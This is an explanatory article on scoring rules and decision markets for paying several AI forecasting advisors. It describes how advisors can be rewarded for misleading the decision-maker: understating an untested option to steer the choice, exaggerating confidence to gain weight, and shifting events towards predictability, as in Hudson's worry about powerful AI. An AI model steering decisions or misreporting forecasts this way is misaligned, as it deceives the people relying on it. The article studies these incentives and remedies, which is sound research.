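# Paying several AI advisors so that none gains by grabbing influence over the final decision

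## The setting: one decision-maker, several AI advisors and a reward for accuracy

People and organisations often ask for forecasts before making a hard decision, and the forecaster may now be an AI model. A decision-maker can consult several models, since one may be better at medical questions and another may have data that the rest lack. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes this practice as increasingly common. In economics, the principal is the person or system that makes the decision and sets the rewards. An advisor is any model or person that reports a forecast to the principal in return for a reward.

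The obvious way to get honest forecasts is to pay for accuracy, with a larger payment the closer the forecast is to the outcome. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to design such payments, and they work as long as the forecast changes nothing. An advisor rarely meets that condition. Its forecast influences what the decision-maker does, its record may affect how much the decision-maker relies on it next time, and a public forecast can alter the event it predicts.

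Finding payments that still lead advisors to report honestly is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired result and looks for rules to produce it. In *Designing Markets for Prediction*, Chen and Pennock (2010) compare the game theorist to a scientist and the mechanism designer to an engineer. Applying the theory to an AI advisor requires assuming that the model has beliefs. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) state this assumption openly in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, where they take the model to have explicit beliefs that its reports may or may not match.

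### The running example

A principal must choose between two actions. Action 1 might be signing with one supplier and action 2 signing with another, where the good outcome is on-time delivery and the bad outcome is late delivery. The true chance of the good outcome is 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2, so action 1 is the right choice, but only the advisors know these probabilities. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes this example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.

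Each advisor reports two conditional forecasts, one for what will happen if the principal takes action 1 and one for action 2. The principal then chooses an action by applying a decision rule to the forecasts. The simplest rule is to take the action with the higher reported chance of success. Because the principal takes only one action, only one of each advisor's two forecasts can be checked against an outcome and scored.

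### Why honesty pays when the forecast changes nothing

Suppose for now that the principal has already committed to action 2, and that an advisor believes the good outcome has a 0.25 chance of happening. The principal needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns the advisor's report and the outcome into a payment.

A poorly chosen payment formula can reward advisors for lying. Suppose an advisor's payment equals the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it believes the chance of success is 0.25, reporting that belief earns 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625 on average, while reporting 0 earns 0.75. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates the same problem with a weather forecaster who earns 0.54 on average for reporting her true belief and 0.7 for pretending to be certain of sunshine.

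A strictly proper scoring rule has no such flaw: its expected payment is highest when the advisor reports its true belief, and only then. Two such rules recur throughout this subject. The logarithmic score, or log score, pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score pays −(p − y)², where p is the reported chance of the good outcome and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. (Some authors add up the squared errors over both outcomes, which doubles the figures and leaves the incentive alone.) Both scores are zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. An advisor with a belief of 0.25 can expect the following:

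| Reported chance | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | −0.250 |
| 0.10 | −0.655 | −0.210 |
| **0.25** | **−0.562** | **−0.188** |
| 0.40 | −0.612 | −0.210 |
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.250 |

If an advisor believes an event has probability q and reports p, its expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this score in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive below q, zero at q and negative above it, so the score is highest when p = q. The expected Brier score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). The advisor's report affects only the first term, which is also highest when p = q.

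The log score can penalize overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score. An advisor that gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity under the log score, whereas the Brier score never falls below −1. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, allow infinite scores in their theory almost solely to include the log score.

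A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is weaker than either. If the advisor counts as right whenever the outcome it called more likely occurs, every report below 0.5 earns the same 0.75 in the example, so an advisor that believes 0.25 loses nothing by reporting 0.01. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper. Developers commonly train language models on this kind of reward, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this makes the models overconfident. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that adding a Brier term to such a reward improves accuracy and calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

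The case for honesty rests on two assumptions. The first is that the advisor maximises its average payment, regardless of risk. A risk-averse advisor would shade its report towards 0.5, where both outcomes pay the same. The principal can correct for this if it knows the advisor's attitude to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that a rule draws out honest reports from such an advisor exactly when the utilities of its payments, rather than the payments themselves, form a proper rule. The second assumption, which fails when the forecaster is an advisor, is that nobody involved can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy and note that most later work shares it.

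### Predictable events pay better

An advisor that is honest about everything has an expected log score of ln 0.5, or about −0.693, if the principal takes action 1. If the principal takes action 2, the expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.562. The advisor knows the exact chance of success in both cases and has done equally good work. It scores better on action 2 because the outcome is easier to predict: action 2 will probably fail, whereas action 1 is equally likely to succeed or fail.

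| True chance of the good outcome | Honest log score | Honest Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | −0.562 | −0.188 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | −0.325 | −0.090 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | −0.056 | −0.010 |

Near-certain failure pays as well as near-certain success, because the label "good" appears nowhere in either formula.

Multiplying a proper score by a positive number or adding a constant keeps it proper, so the principal could pay each advisor $1,000 × (1 − squared error). An honest advisor then expects $750 if the principal takes action 1 and $812.50 if it takes action 2. Action 1 is better for the principal, but the advisor expects $62.50 less from it.

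The incentive for honesty can't be separated from this premium on predictability, because both come from the shape of the same curve. The expected score for an honest report, plotted against the true chance, is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at 0.5. The expected score for any fixed report is a straight line, which touches the curve at the one point where that report is honest. Because the curve bends upwards, the line lies below it everywhere else, and the vertical gap is what a dishonest advisor loses. Under the log score, for example, an advisor who believes the chance is 0.25 but reports 0.5 loses 0.131 in expected score. Flattening the curve to remove the premium would also remove the penalty for lying. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve, one that bends upwards throughout, and that every such curve yields a strictly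 proper rule.

The principal can tilt the expected-score curve by adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome. The rule stays proper, but the lowest expected score may no longer be at a probability of 0.5. Schemes that pay by results use this. Hudson's statement that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores to more extreme probabilities is therefore slightly too strong. It holds for rules that treat the outcomes alike, such as the log and Brier scores.

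Forecasters have long known that the premium makes scores hard to compare. Gneiting and Raftery caution that a score that looks good for one place or season may be poor for another, because some weather is easier to predict, so a fair comparison has to use the same set of events. Unlike a weather forecaster, an advisor whose report helps to choose the action has some say over which event is scored, so the premium gives it a motive to steer the decision towards events that are easier to predict.

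### Influence over the action, over weight and over the world

Influence over the action is an advisor's power to change what the principal does. In the running example, an advisor can easily have this power if the principal relies on it alone and takes the action with the higher reported chance. Reporting any chance below 0.25 for action 1 then switches the choice to action 2, which may earn the advisor a higher reward.

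When there are several advisors, each may also be able to influence its weight, meaning its share in the combined forecast or its chance of being the one the principal follows. Suppose that advisor A correctly puts action 1 at 0.5, advisor B mistakenly puts it at 0.2, and both put action 2 at 0.25. If A has weight w, the combined forecast for action 1 is 0.5w + 0.2(1 − w), which exceeds 0.25 only when w is more than one sixth. Below that, the principal picks the wrong supplier. An advisor that wants a say in the decision therefore has a reason to seek weight, and some ways of setting weights are easy to exploit. Luo and colleagues point out that when weights depend on the confidence that models report, independent AI services may exaggerate it to gain influence or rewards.

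An advisor has influence over the world when its forecast changes the chance of the event, which researchers call performative prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI model predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their version, three forecasts are honest, meaning that they match the actual chance of a run once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the log score, the 60% forecast earns about −0.673 on average and the other two earn about −0.325 each, so the model is paid the same for a forecast that makes a run likely as for one that makes it unlikely. They also prove that the best-paid forecast is in general not honest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, similarly finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating the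 event in yes-or-no questions.

Conditional forecasts partly solve this problem. Boeken and colleagues consider a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, after which there are few cases. In the extreme version, no single forecast can be right. If the forecaster instead states what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it, a correct forecast is possible again, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy. The running example assumes this, since the suppliers' chances stay at 0.5 and 0.25 whatever the advisors report. The assumption would fail if, say, a pessimistic forecast led the second supplier's bank to cut off its credit. Even when the assumption holds, advisors can still influence which action is taken.

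### What counts as pay for a model

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to a human expert's fee is the reward, the number that training adjusts the model to increase. Developers already use proper scores in training. When they train language models to predict text, they minimise the negative of the log score, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. In later stages of training, they can score whole forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events with known outcomes, varying only which of five strictly proper scores served as the reward. On 965 further questions, the average squared error fell from 0.186 before training to 0.165 with both the log and the Brier reward. Average calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier reward and to 0.043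 with the log reward. The main comparison used one training run per reward, so small differences between rewards may be chance, but the gain over the original model is much larger.

Practice also differs slightly from theory. Turtel and colleagues kept every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst log score was about −6.9 instead of minus infinity. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents mainly on the Brier score, notes that with such a floor the log score is no longer exactly proper.

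Selection can have the same effect as an explicit reward. A developer who keeps only the best-scoring models from a batch favours whatever raised their scores, and so do customers who drop a weaker product. Hudson lists selection and economic competition among the ways a model could come to make forecasts for the sake of their effects, even if no step of its training calculates those effects.

A third kind of reward is future weight. In the standard scheme for learning from expert advice, which Chen and Pennock describe, an algorithm gives each advisor a weight, with all weights adding up to 1, and adjusts the weights over many rounds. It is designed to keep total loss almost as low as that of the best single advisor. An advisor that predicts well isn't paid money but gains a larger share of the next forecast. The reward can also be ordinary money, which goes to the firm that runs the model,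 and the firm may have its own reasons to tune the model's reports. The trained model itself may not pursue any of these rewards, since training may leave it only with habits that happened to score well.

### Equilibrium, truthfulness and budget balance

When several advisors report, the best report for one may depend on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no advisor can raise its expected reward by changing only its own report.

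A scheme is truthful, or incentive-compatible, if an advisor maximises its expected reward by reporting its true belief. In the strong version, this holds whatever the other advisors report. A weaker version requires only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is an advisor's best reply when all the others are honest. Such a scheme may also have dishonest equilibria.

Budget balance means that payments to the advisors add up to what they staked, so the principal neither gains nor loses. Luo and colleagues use a looser form in which the principal may keep a surplus but never makes a loss. Balance is optional. Chen and Pennock observe that someone who wants information may be happy to pay for it, and Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, note that a larger reward can compensate for the effort of gathering information. The total payment grows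 with the number of advisors. Three honest advisors, each paid on the $1,000 scale above, cost the principal an expected $2,250 if it takes action 1. The principal can bring the total to zero by paying each advisor only the difference between its own score and the others' average score, but an advisor can then lose money.

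## How a reward for accuracy pays an advisor to steer the decision

### Forecasts that change their own event

Suppose the principal has already signed with the second supplier and wants a single, unconditional forecast of on-time delivery. The supplier's bank also sees the forecast, and tightens the supplier's credit if the forecast is low. If the advisor reports 0.25, the true chance of on-time delivery is 0.25, but a lower report reduces that chance.

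Oesterheld and colleagues model such cases with a function f, where f(p) is the probability the advisor assigns to the good outcome if it reports p. An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. At least one exists whenever f is continuous.

An advisor that maximizes its expected score need not report a fixed point. Its expected Brier score is now −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)). The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The second is the penalty for unpredictability, which shrinks as the true chance f(p) approaches 0 or 1. The advisor can now affect both terms, so it will give up some accuracy to make the outcome more predictable.

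In their simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues use straight-line functions. For the supplier, this means f(p) = 0.25 + k(p − 0.25), where k is how far the true chance moves for each point the forecast moves. The only honest forecast is 0.25, whatever the value of k below 1, and it always earns −0.1875. The best-paid forecast is different:

| Strength of influence, k | Best-paid forecast | Resulting true chance | Expected Brier score |
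|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.1875 |
| 0.10 | 0.219 | 0.247 | −0.1867 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.219 | −0.1797 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.167 | −0.1667 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.0500 |

With k at one third, the advisor reports that on-time delivery is impossible when its chance is one in six. With k at 0.8, the forecast is wrong by only five points, so the advisor's record looks good even though its report cut the chance of success from 25% to 5%. Checking forecasts against outcomes would therefore miss the worst case in the table.

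In general, when the best-paid report lies strictly between 0 and 1, its error equals the advisor's influence at that point times the slope of the U-shaped curve of honest scores, divided by the curvature. The error is zero only if the advisor has no influence there or the curve is flat there, which for the Brier score means a forecast of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, there is zero probability that the best-paid forecast is an honest one between 0 and 1.

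The error is also limited to at most k/2 in yes-or-no forecasts under the Brier score, and the advisor with k at one third reaches that limit. Oesterheld and colleagues put the corresponding limit for the log score at about 0.22k, so the log score leaves less room for this kind of lie. Neither limit does much to constrain how far the advisor can move the event. In one of their examples, a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.024 + 0.97p, up to a ceiling of 0.8, and the only honest forecast is 0.8. Its Brier score is −0.16. A forecast of 0 scores better, at −0.024, because it brings the true chance down to 2.4%.

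Oesterheld and colleagues ran 1,000 random cases of forecasts over five outcomes, of which 948 finished. The average distance between the best-paid forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, treating each set of five probabilities as a point in space. They didn't model any of the cases on a real forecaster, so the result shows that errors needn't be tiny but is weak evidence of how large they would be in practice.

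### Can a better score prevent this?

For yes-or-no questions, a principal that knows an upper limit on the advisor's influence can make the error as small as it likes by using a scoring rule with an exponential curve. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability being forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the chance is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. They prove that every rule achieving such small errors has this defect. A model trained on such a rule might forecast well in one range of probabilities and badly in another.

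With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The smallest guaranteed error grows at least in proportion to the advisor's influence when that influence is small.

A perfectly accurate advisor would still have a motive to steer. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the U-shaped curve still gives some a higher reward than others. In a yes-or-no question, the highest or the lowest of these forecasts always earns the most, as in the bank-run example. Hudson worries that a powerful AI might push the world towards predictability, and notes that dead people are more predictable than living ones. An AI would need far more influence to do that than it gets from forecasting a delivery date.

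The problem disappears if the advisor takes the world as given and only tries to match it. Suppose that k is 0.25 and the advisor first reports 0.60. The true chance becomes 0.338, so the advisor reports 0.338 next time. That moves the true chance to 0.272, and repeating the process moves it to 0.255 and on towards the honest 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning procedures of this kind settle on fixed points under suitable conditions. Which fixed point they reach depends on where they start, and the advisor never chooses one because it would score better. However, the principal can't ensure through the payment formula alone that the advisor forecasts this way.

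### Conditional forecasts and the action nobody takes

A principal that is still choosing between suppliers can instead ask for conditional forecasts, which avoid this problem if they affect delivery only through the choice of supplier. Boeken and colleagues show why that condition matters. If we know only which factors influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the action fully separates the forecast from the outcome.

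A hidden common cause can break the separation. Suppose the principal also acts on a private tip about a strike at one of the suppliers. The forecasts then affect how strong a tip must be to change the principal's decision, and therefore how often action 2 succeeds when the principal takes it. The running example has no such tips.

Conditional forecasts give an advisor a new incentive to steer the decision, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for actions the principal might take from those that are also correct for actions it will not take. No observation can expose an error in a forecast for an action the principal will not take, so the advisor can use that forecast solely to influence the choice.

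Othman and Sandholm used the running example to show how. The principal follows the higher forecast. The advisor reports the true 0.25 for action 2 and chooses what to say about action 1:

| Forecast for action 1 | Action taken | True chance of success | Advisor's expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 1 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.780 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.562 |
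| 0.01 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.562 |

A mild lie lowers the advisor's expected score, because the principal still takes action 1 and scores the false forecast. Reporting 0.20 for action 1 makes the principal switch to action 2, where the advisor's forecast is accurate, and raises the advisor's expected score from −0.693 to −0.562. The principal's chance of on-time delivery falls by half. Reporting 0.01 would give the advisor the same expected score, since nobody learns how action 1 would have turned out.

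The advisor could also get this result by overstating action 2, but it would have to report more than 0.50 for that action, and the principal would score that forecast. A report of 0.51 earns about −0.703, which is less than honesty earns, whereas understating the better option carries no penalty.

When the bank reacted to a single forecast, the advisor had to give up some accuracy to influence it, and gained little if that influence was small. Here, however, every forecast that the principal checks can be perfectly accurate, and a tiny change in the report can reverse the decision if the two actions are close.

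Steering does no harm when the better action is also the more predictable one. If the first supplier succeeded 90% of the time and the second 50%, the advisor would want the principal to pick the first. When the better action is less predictable, the advisor's interests conflict with the principal's, sometimes severely. If one action has a 0.6 chance of success and another has a 0.01 chance, an honest forecast earns −0.673 on average for the first and −0.056 for the second, so the advisor prefers the action that will almost certainly fail. To get that action chosen while forecasting it honestly, the advisor must report less than 0.01 for the better one. A sensible person might doubt that report, but a principal bound to follow the highest forecast would act on it.

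### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm proved that, for a principal with one advisor, a large class of scoring formulas can't remove the advisor's incentive to steer the decision.

Their theorem says that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when the principal uses the max decision rule, which means taking the action whose forecast it likes best. A scoring rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes leaves the scores unchanged, so that a correct forecast of 25% success earns the same as a correct forecast of 25% failure. In Hudson's version of their terms, a scheme is quasi-strictly proper if it meets two conditions. First, every best-paid report must lead the principal to the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and must be true about that action. Second, honesty about the other actions must never lower the advisor's pay, though it need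 not raise it.

The word "quasi" is needed because no rule that always picks the same action from the same forecasts can be fully strict. Suppose two advisors agree about the action the principal will take but disagree about another one, and each could submit the other's report without changing the choice. Since they agree about the only outcome that anyone will observe, they expect the same payment from either report, and honesty can't be strictly better for both. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) note in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that experts have no incentive to be accurate about actions the decision-maker never tests.

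The weaker, quasi-strict goal fails because of the U-shaped curve, at least for scores that depend only on the forecast for the action taken. By symmetry, the curve is lowest at 0.5. When the principal's best action has an even chance of success, an honest advisor therefore gets the lowest score that honesty can earn, while a lie that carries no penalty would raise its score. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for forecasts that influence events more generally: ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even when conditioning has ensured that a correct forecast exists.

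The theorem applies only when there is a single advisor, the choice involves no randomness, and the score is neutral between outcomes. A principal could drop the last assumption by paying more for good outcomes, but Hudson objects that the principal would then have to put a value on every outcome in advance, which people find very hard.

### Paying each advisor for its improvement

A more familiar remedy is to bring in other advisors and pay them to correct a false forecast. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes such a scheme, called a market scoring rule. The principal posts an opening forecast, and any advisor may replace the current forecast with its own. Once the outcome is known, each advisor receives the score of its forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so an advisor that made the forecast worse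 has to pay.

In the earlier case, the principal is committed to action 2 and nobody can affect delivery. The forecast starts at 0.50, and each advisor is paid $1,000 times the change in log score from the previous forecast to their own. Advisor A moves the forecast to 0.40, and advisor B moves it to the true probability, 0.25. On average A earns $81 and B earns $50. The total of $131 is what the principal would have paid one advisor, on average, for moving the forecast directly from 0.50 to 0.25, because each intermediate score is added to one advisor's payment and subtracted from the next advisor's.

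The subsidy therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, not on the number of advisors. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that the scheme avoids paying for the same information twice. If the log score is multiplied by a constant b and the opening forecast gives n outcomes equal chances, the principal can lose at most b ln n, which is $693 in this example. The principal loses that much only if the last advisor is certain and right. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes the loss as the cost of gathering the information.

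Traders often see the same scheme as a market in shares that pay $1 if a given outcome occurs. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) gives the standard formulas. If traders hold q₁ shares in on-time delivery and q₂ in late delivery, the total they have paid is the change in b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)) since the market opened. The current price of an on-time share is e^(q₁/b) divided by e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b), and serves as the forecast. To move that price from 0.50 to 0.25, a trader buys about 1,099 late shares for $693. The trader gains about $405 if delivery is late and loses $693 if it is on time, the same as under the scoring version. A larger b makes prices harder to move and raises the principal's maximum loss.

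As long as the forecasts don't affect anything, an advisor that considers only its current payment does best by reporting honestly. Subtracting the score of the forecast it replaces doesn't change its best report, because it can't alter that score. Chen and colleagues warn that an advisor with several turns may do better by misleading the others first and being paid for the correction later.

### Why a decision market can reward the worse choice

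A decision market applies this idea to a choice by running one market for each possible action. The principal compares the final forecasts and then acts. Hanson, who proposed such markets in 1999, suggested cancelling the markets for the actions not taken. Since only one market pays out, the principal's maximum subsidy need not rise with the number of actions.

Chen and colleagues show how this goes wrong when a company chooses between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If it reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, the solar market is void and the trader earns nothing for its correction. If it instead reports 1/3 for solar and falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar. The trader's solar forecast is accurate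 and much better than the previous one, so it expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score. By the trader's own estimates, its false report lowers the company's chance of profit from 2/5 to 1/3.

A lone advisor prefers the action with the most predictable outcome. A trader in a decision market is paid only for improving on the previous forecast, so it wants the principal to take the action for which the market's forecast is most wrong. Sometimes this helps the principal. If the market puts action 1 at 0.30 and action 2 at its true 0.25, a trader that corrects action 1 to 0.50 expects $87 on the scale above, and the principal goes ahead with the better supplier.

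If instead the market's estimate is correct for action 1 (0.50) but wrong for action 2 (0.40), an honest last trader earns nothing. The trader can expect to earn $50 by reporting 0.20 for action 1 and the true 0.25 for action 2, which gets the worse supplier chosen.

Another trader could reverse the lie by restoring action 1 to 0.50. That would switch the choice back, and the trader would expect to earn $223, all of it at the liar's expense. The lie is therefore attractive mainly to a trader that expects to trade last, or that expects the others to mistake its report for real information. Adding advisors helps only while someone who knows the report is false can still respond, and nobody can respond to the last trader in a market that closes at a fixed time.

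Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this as long as the principal simply follows the highest forecast, because, as Wang and Pfeiffer note, no rule can always reward the truth in such a decision market. Like Chen and colleagues, they favour having the principal choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being tested. Brown and McCormick, who spent late 2025 building a market system to support group decisions, still describe turning market forecasts into decisions as a hard problem, and report that their system has no principled way to do it.

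## Rewarding each advisor separately: random choice, pay by results and divided roles

### Giving every action a chance

In the running example, an advisor can safely lie about action 1 because the lie ensures that nobody tests the forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) removes this safety by having the principal choose partly at random. The principal can still take its preferred action almost every time, but every other action must have some chance of being chosen. The principal then divides the advisor's score by the probability of choosing the action it took.

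Suppose the principal takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. The principal multiplies the advisor's score by about 1.01 in the first case and by 100 in the second. Without this adjustment, an advisor would still expect a higher score from steering the decision. An honest advisor would expect a log score of −0.692, while one that reported 0.20 for action 1 would expect −0.566.

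To see why the adjustment works, let φ₁ and φ₂ be the chances of the two actions, and let s₁ and s₂ be the scores the advisor would expect for its two forecasts if the principal were sure to test each one. The advisor's expected pay is φ₁ × (s₁/φ₁) + φ₂ × (s₂/φ₂) = s₁ + s₂. The chances cancel, so the advisor gains nothing by using its report to change them. Both scores are proper, so honesty maximises each of them.

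| Forecast for action 1 | Likely action | Expected score for action 1 | Expected score for action 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 1 | −0.693 | −0.562 | −1.255 |
| 0.20 | 2 | −0.916 | −0.562 | −1.479 |
| 0.01 | 2 | −2.308 | −0.562 | −2.870 |

The lie that used to raise the advisor's score now lowers it, and a bigger lie lowers it further. In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked, unless the assistant gives those questions proportionately more weight.

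The same adjustment fixes decision markets. In the earlier case where only the forecast for action 2 was wrong, the last trader could profit only by lying to get the worse supplier chosen. With the adjustment, it expects to earn $50 for correcting that forecast, whichever action the principal is likely to take, and adding the lie about action 1 would cost it $223.

Advisors don't need to know the chances in advance. The principal can look at the final forecasts, pick any set of chances that gives every action some chance of being chosen, and adjust the scores to match. The advisors only have to trust that every action will have some chance. This condition is necessary in a market, because no scoring formula makes honesty strictly best about an action that the principal will never take. There are exceptions with a single advisor, but Chen and colleagues show that they occur only at isolated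 forecasts and doubt that they have any practical use.

### What random choice costs

Suppose that on-time delivery is worth $100,000 to the principal, and that it pays an advisor $1,000 × (1 − squared error), divided by the chance of the action taken. An honest advisor expects $750 for its forecast of action 1 and $812.50 for its forecast of action 2, or $1,562.50 in all. That total stays the same however the principal sets the chances, but the risks do not:

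| Chance of taking the worse supplier | Average loss from taking it | Payment if the principal takes it and delivery is late |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,500 | $9,375 |
| 1% | $250 | $93,750 |
| 0.1% | $25 | $937,500 |

The closer the principal gets to always taking the best action, the larger the payment it must be ready to make. Chen and colleagues prove that if the chance of any action can fall arbitrarily close to zero, the principal's worst-case loss has no limit. The expected payment also grows with the number of actions, because the advisor earns as much on average as it would if the principal tested every forecast.

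A principal with a fixed budget can calculate the smallest chance it can give each action without risking going over budget. It divides the largest payment the action's market could require, before any adjustment, by the budget. Suppose two markets open at 0.50, pay $1,000 times the improvement in log score, and end at 0.50 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. The second market could pay out at most $405, so a principal with a budget of $10,000 must take action 2 at least 4.05% of the time. All the remaining probability can go to action 1. If the minimum chances add up to more than one, the principal can't afford the scheme.

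Capping the payments doesn't work. Suppose the principal takes the less favoured supplier 1% of the time but never pays more than $10,000. Every payment for that supplier would hit the cap, so the advisor expects $100 from it whatever it reports. An honest advisor expects $850 in total, but one that lies to make action 2 the favourite expects $912.50. The $62.50 difference is the old premium on predictability. Even without a cap, the scheme assumes that advisors don't mind risk, which is a demanding assumption when more than half of an advisor's expected pay comes from an event with a 1% chance.

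A harder problem is whether the principal will keep its promise to choose at random. Once it has honest forecasts, it does better to ignore the random draw and take the best action. If the advisors expect this, they have the same reason to lie as before. Chen and colleagues call a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower of two developers "simply not credible behavior". The problem is worst where the stakes are highest. If the principal would refuse any action it believed might be catastrophic, an advisor could get an action ruled out by forecasting a catastrophe, and the forecast would never be tested.

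Hudson raises two further objections. The formula needs the exact chance that people give each action, which they may not know. Training also takes very large amounts of data when chances are very small. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, training will test it about once in a million decisions, and until then the huge multiplier has no effect on the model.

Some evidence suggests that the method works when the chances are large enough to matter. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated simple learning programs that advised a principal on which of two urns to pick. A good urn held two thirds red balls and a bad one held one third. Each program saw a private sample and revised the previous program's forecast. With random choice and adjusted scores, the programs quickly learned to report accurately,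 and the group trained as efficiently as a single program that saw all the samples. When the principal always picked the favourite, the programs learned to manipulate, though the decisions were often surprisingly good. These programs had only a small table of adjustable numbers, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

### Moving the risk with securities

Under the adjusted scores, an advisor may owe the principal a large sum. Wang and Pfeiffer avoid this by having advisors buy shares. Each share is in a given action and outcome, and pays only if both occur. It then pays $1 divided by the chance of the action being chosen, so a share in an action with a 1% chance pays $100.

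Suppose a trader moves the forecast for action 2 from 0.50 to the true 0.25, again by buying about 1,099 late-delivery shares for $693. If the principal takes action 2 with a 1% chance, the trader's profit under the two versions is roughly as follows:

| Event | Chance | Adjusted scores | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal takes action 1 | 99% | $0 | −$693 |
| Principal takes action 2, late delivery | 0.75% | +$40,500 | +$109,200 |
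| Principal takes action 2, on-time delivery | 0.25% | −$69,300 | −$693 |

The trader expects to gain about $131 either way. With shares, it can never lose more than it paid, so the principal doesn't have to collect debts. But the trader loses its whole stake 99% of the time, even when its forecast was right.

The principal takes on the risk that the trader sheds, and can't calculate its largest possible loss beforehand. A trader who buys one on-time share and one late share in action 2 pays $1 and leaves the forecast unchanged, but gains a 1% chance of $100. This is a fair lottery ticket, and the trader can buy as many as it likes. Wang and Pfeiffer show that the principal can limit its exposure by having traders sell shares to it instead, but the traders then bear the open-ended debts again. Outside insurers could also take on the lottery payouts. Each version assumes that somebody can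 cover a rare, very large loss, and the principal must still sometimes take an action it believes is worse.

### Scoring forecasts of a proxy

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) removes the randomness by scoring advisors on something other than the outcome. In the basic version, the principal has a private hint about one of the actions, and the advisors forecast what that hint is. The principal can check those forecasts before it acts. Since its decision doesn't affect anyone's pay, it can take the action that looks best.

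Suppose a hint about a supplier is favourable two thirds of the time if the supplier would deliver on time and one third of the time if it would not. At first, both outcomes are equally likely. An advisor that receives a favourable hint believes that the chance of on-time delivery is 2/3. The chance that the principal's hint is also favourable is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9, so the advisor reports 5/9. The principal can work out what the advisor knows from this report.

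Forecasting through a proxy weakens the reward for information. At $1,000 times the improvement in log score, moving the forecast from 1/2 to 5/9 earns the advisor about $6 on average. If the principal could score the forecast on delivery itself, moving it from 1/2 to 2/3 would earn about $57. The principal can compensate by raising the $1,000 multiplier.

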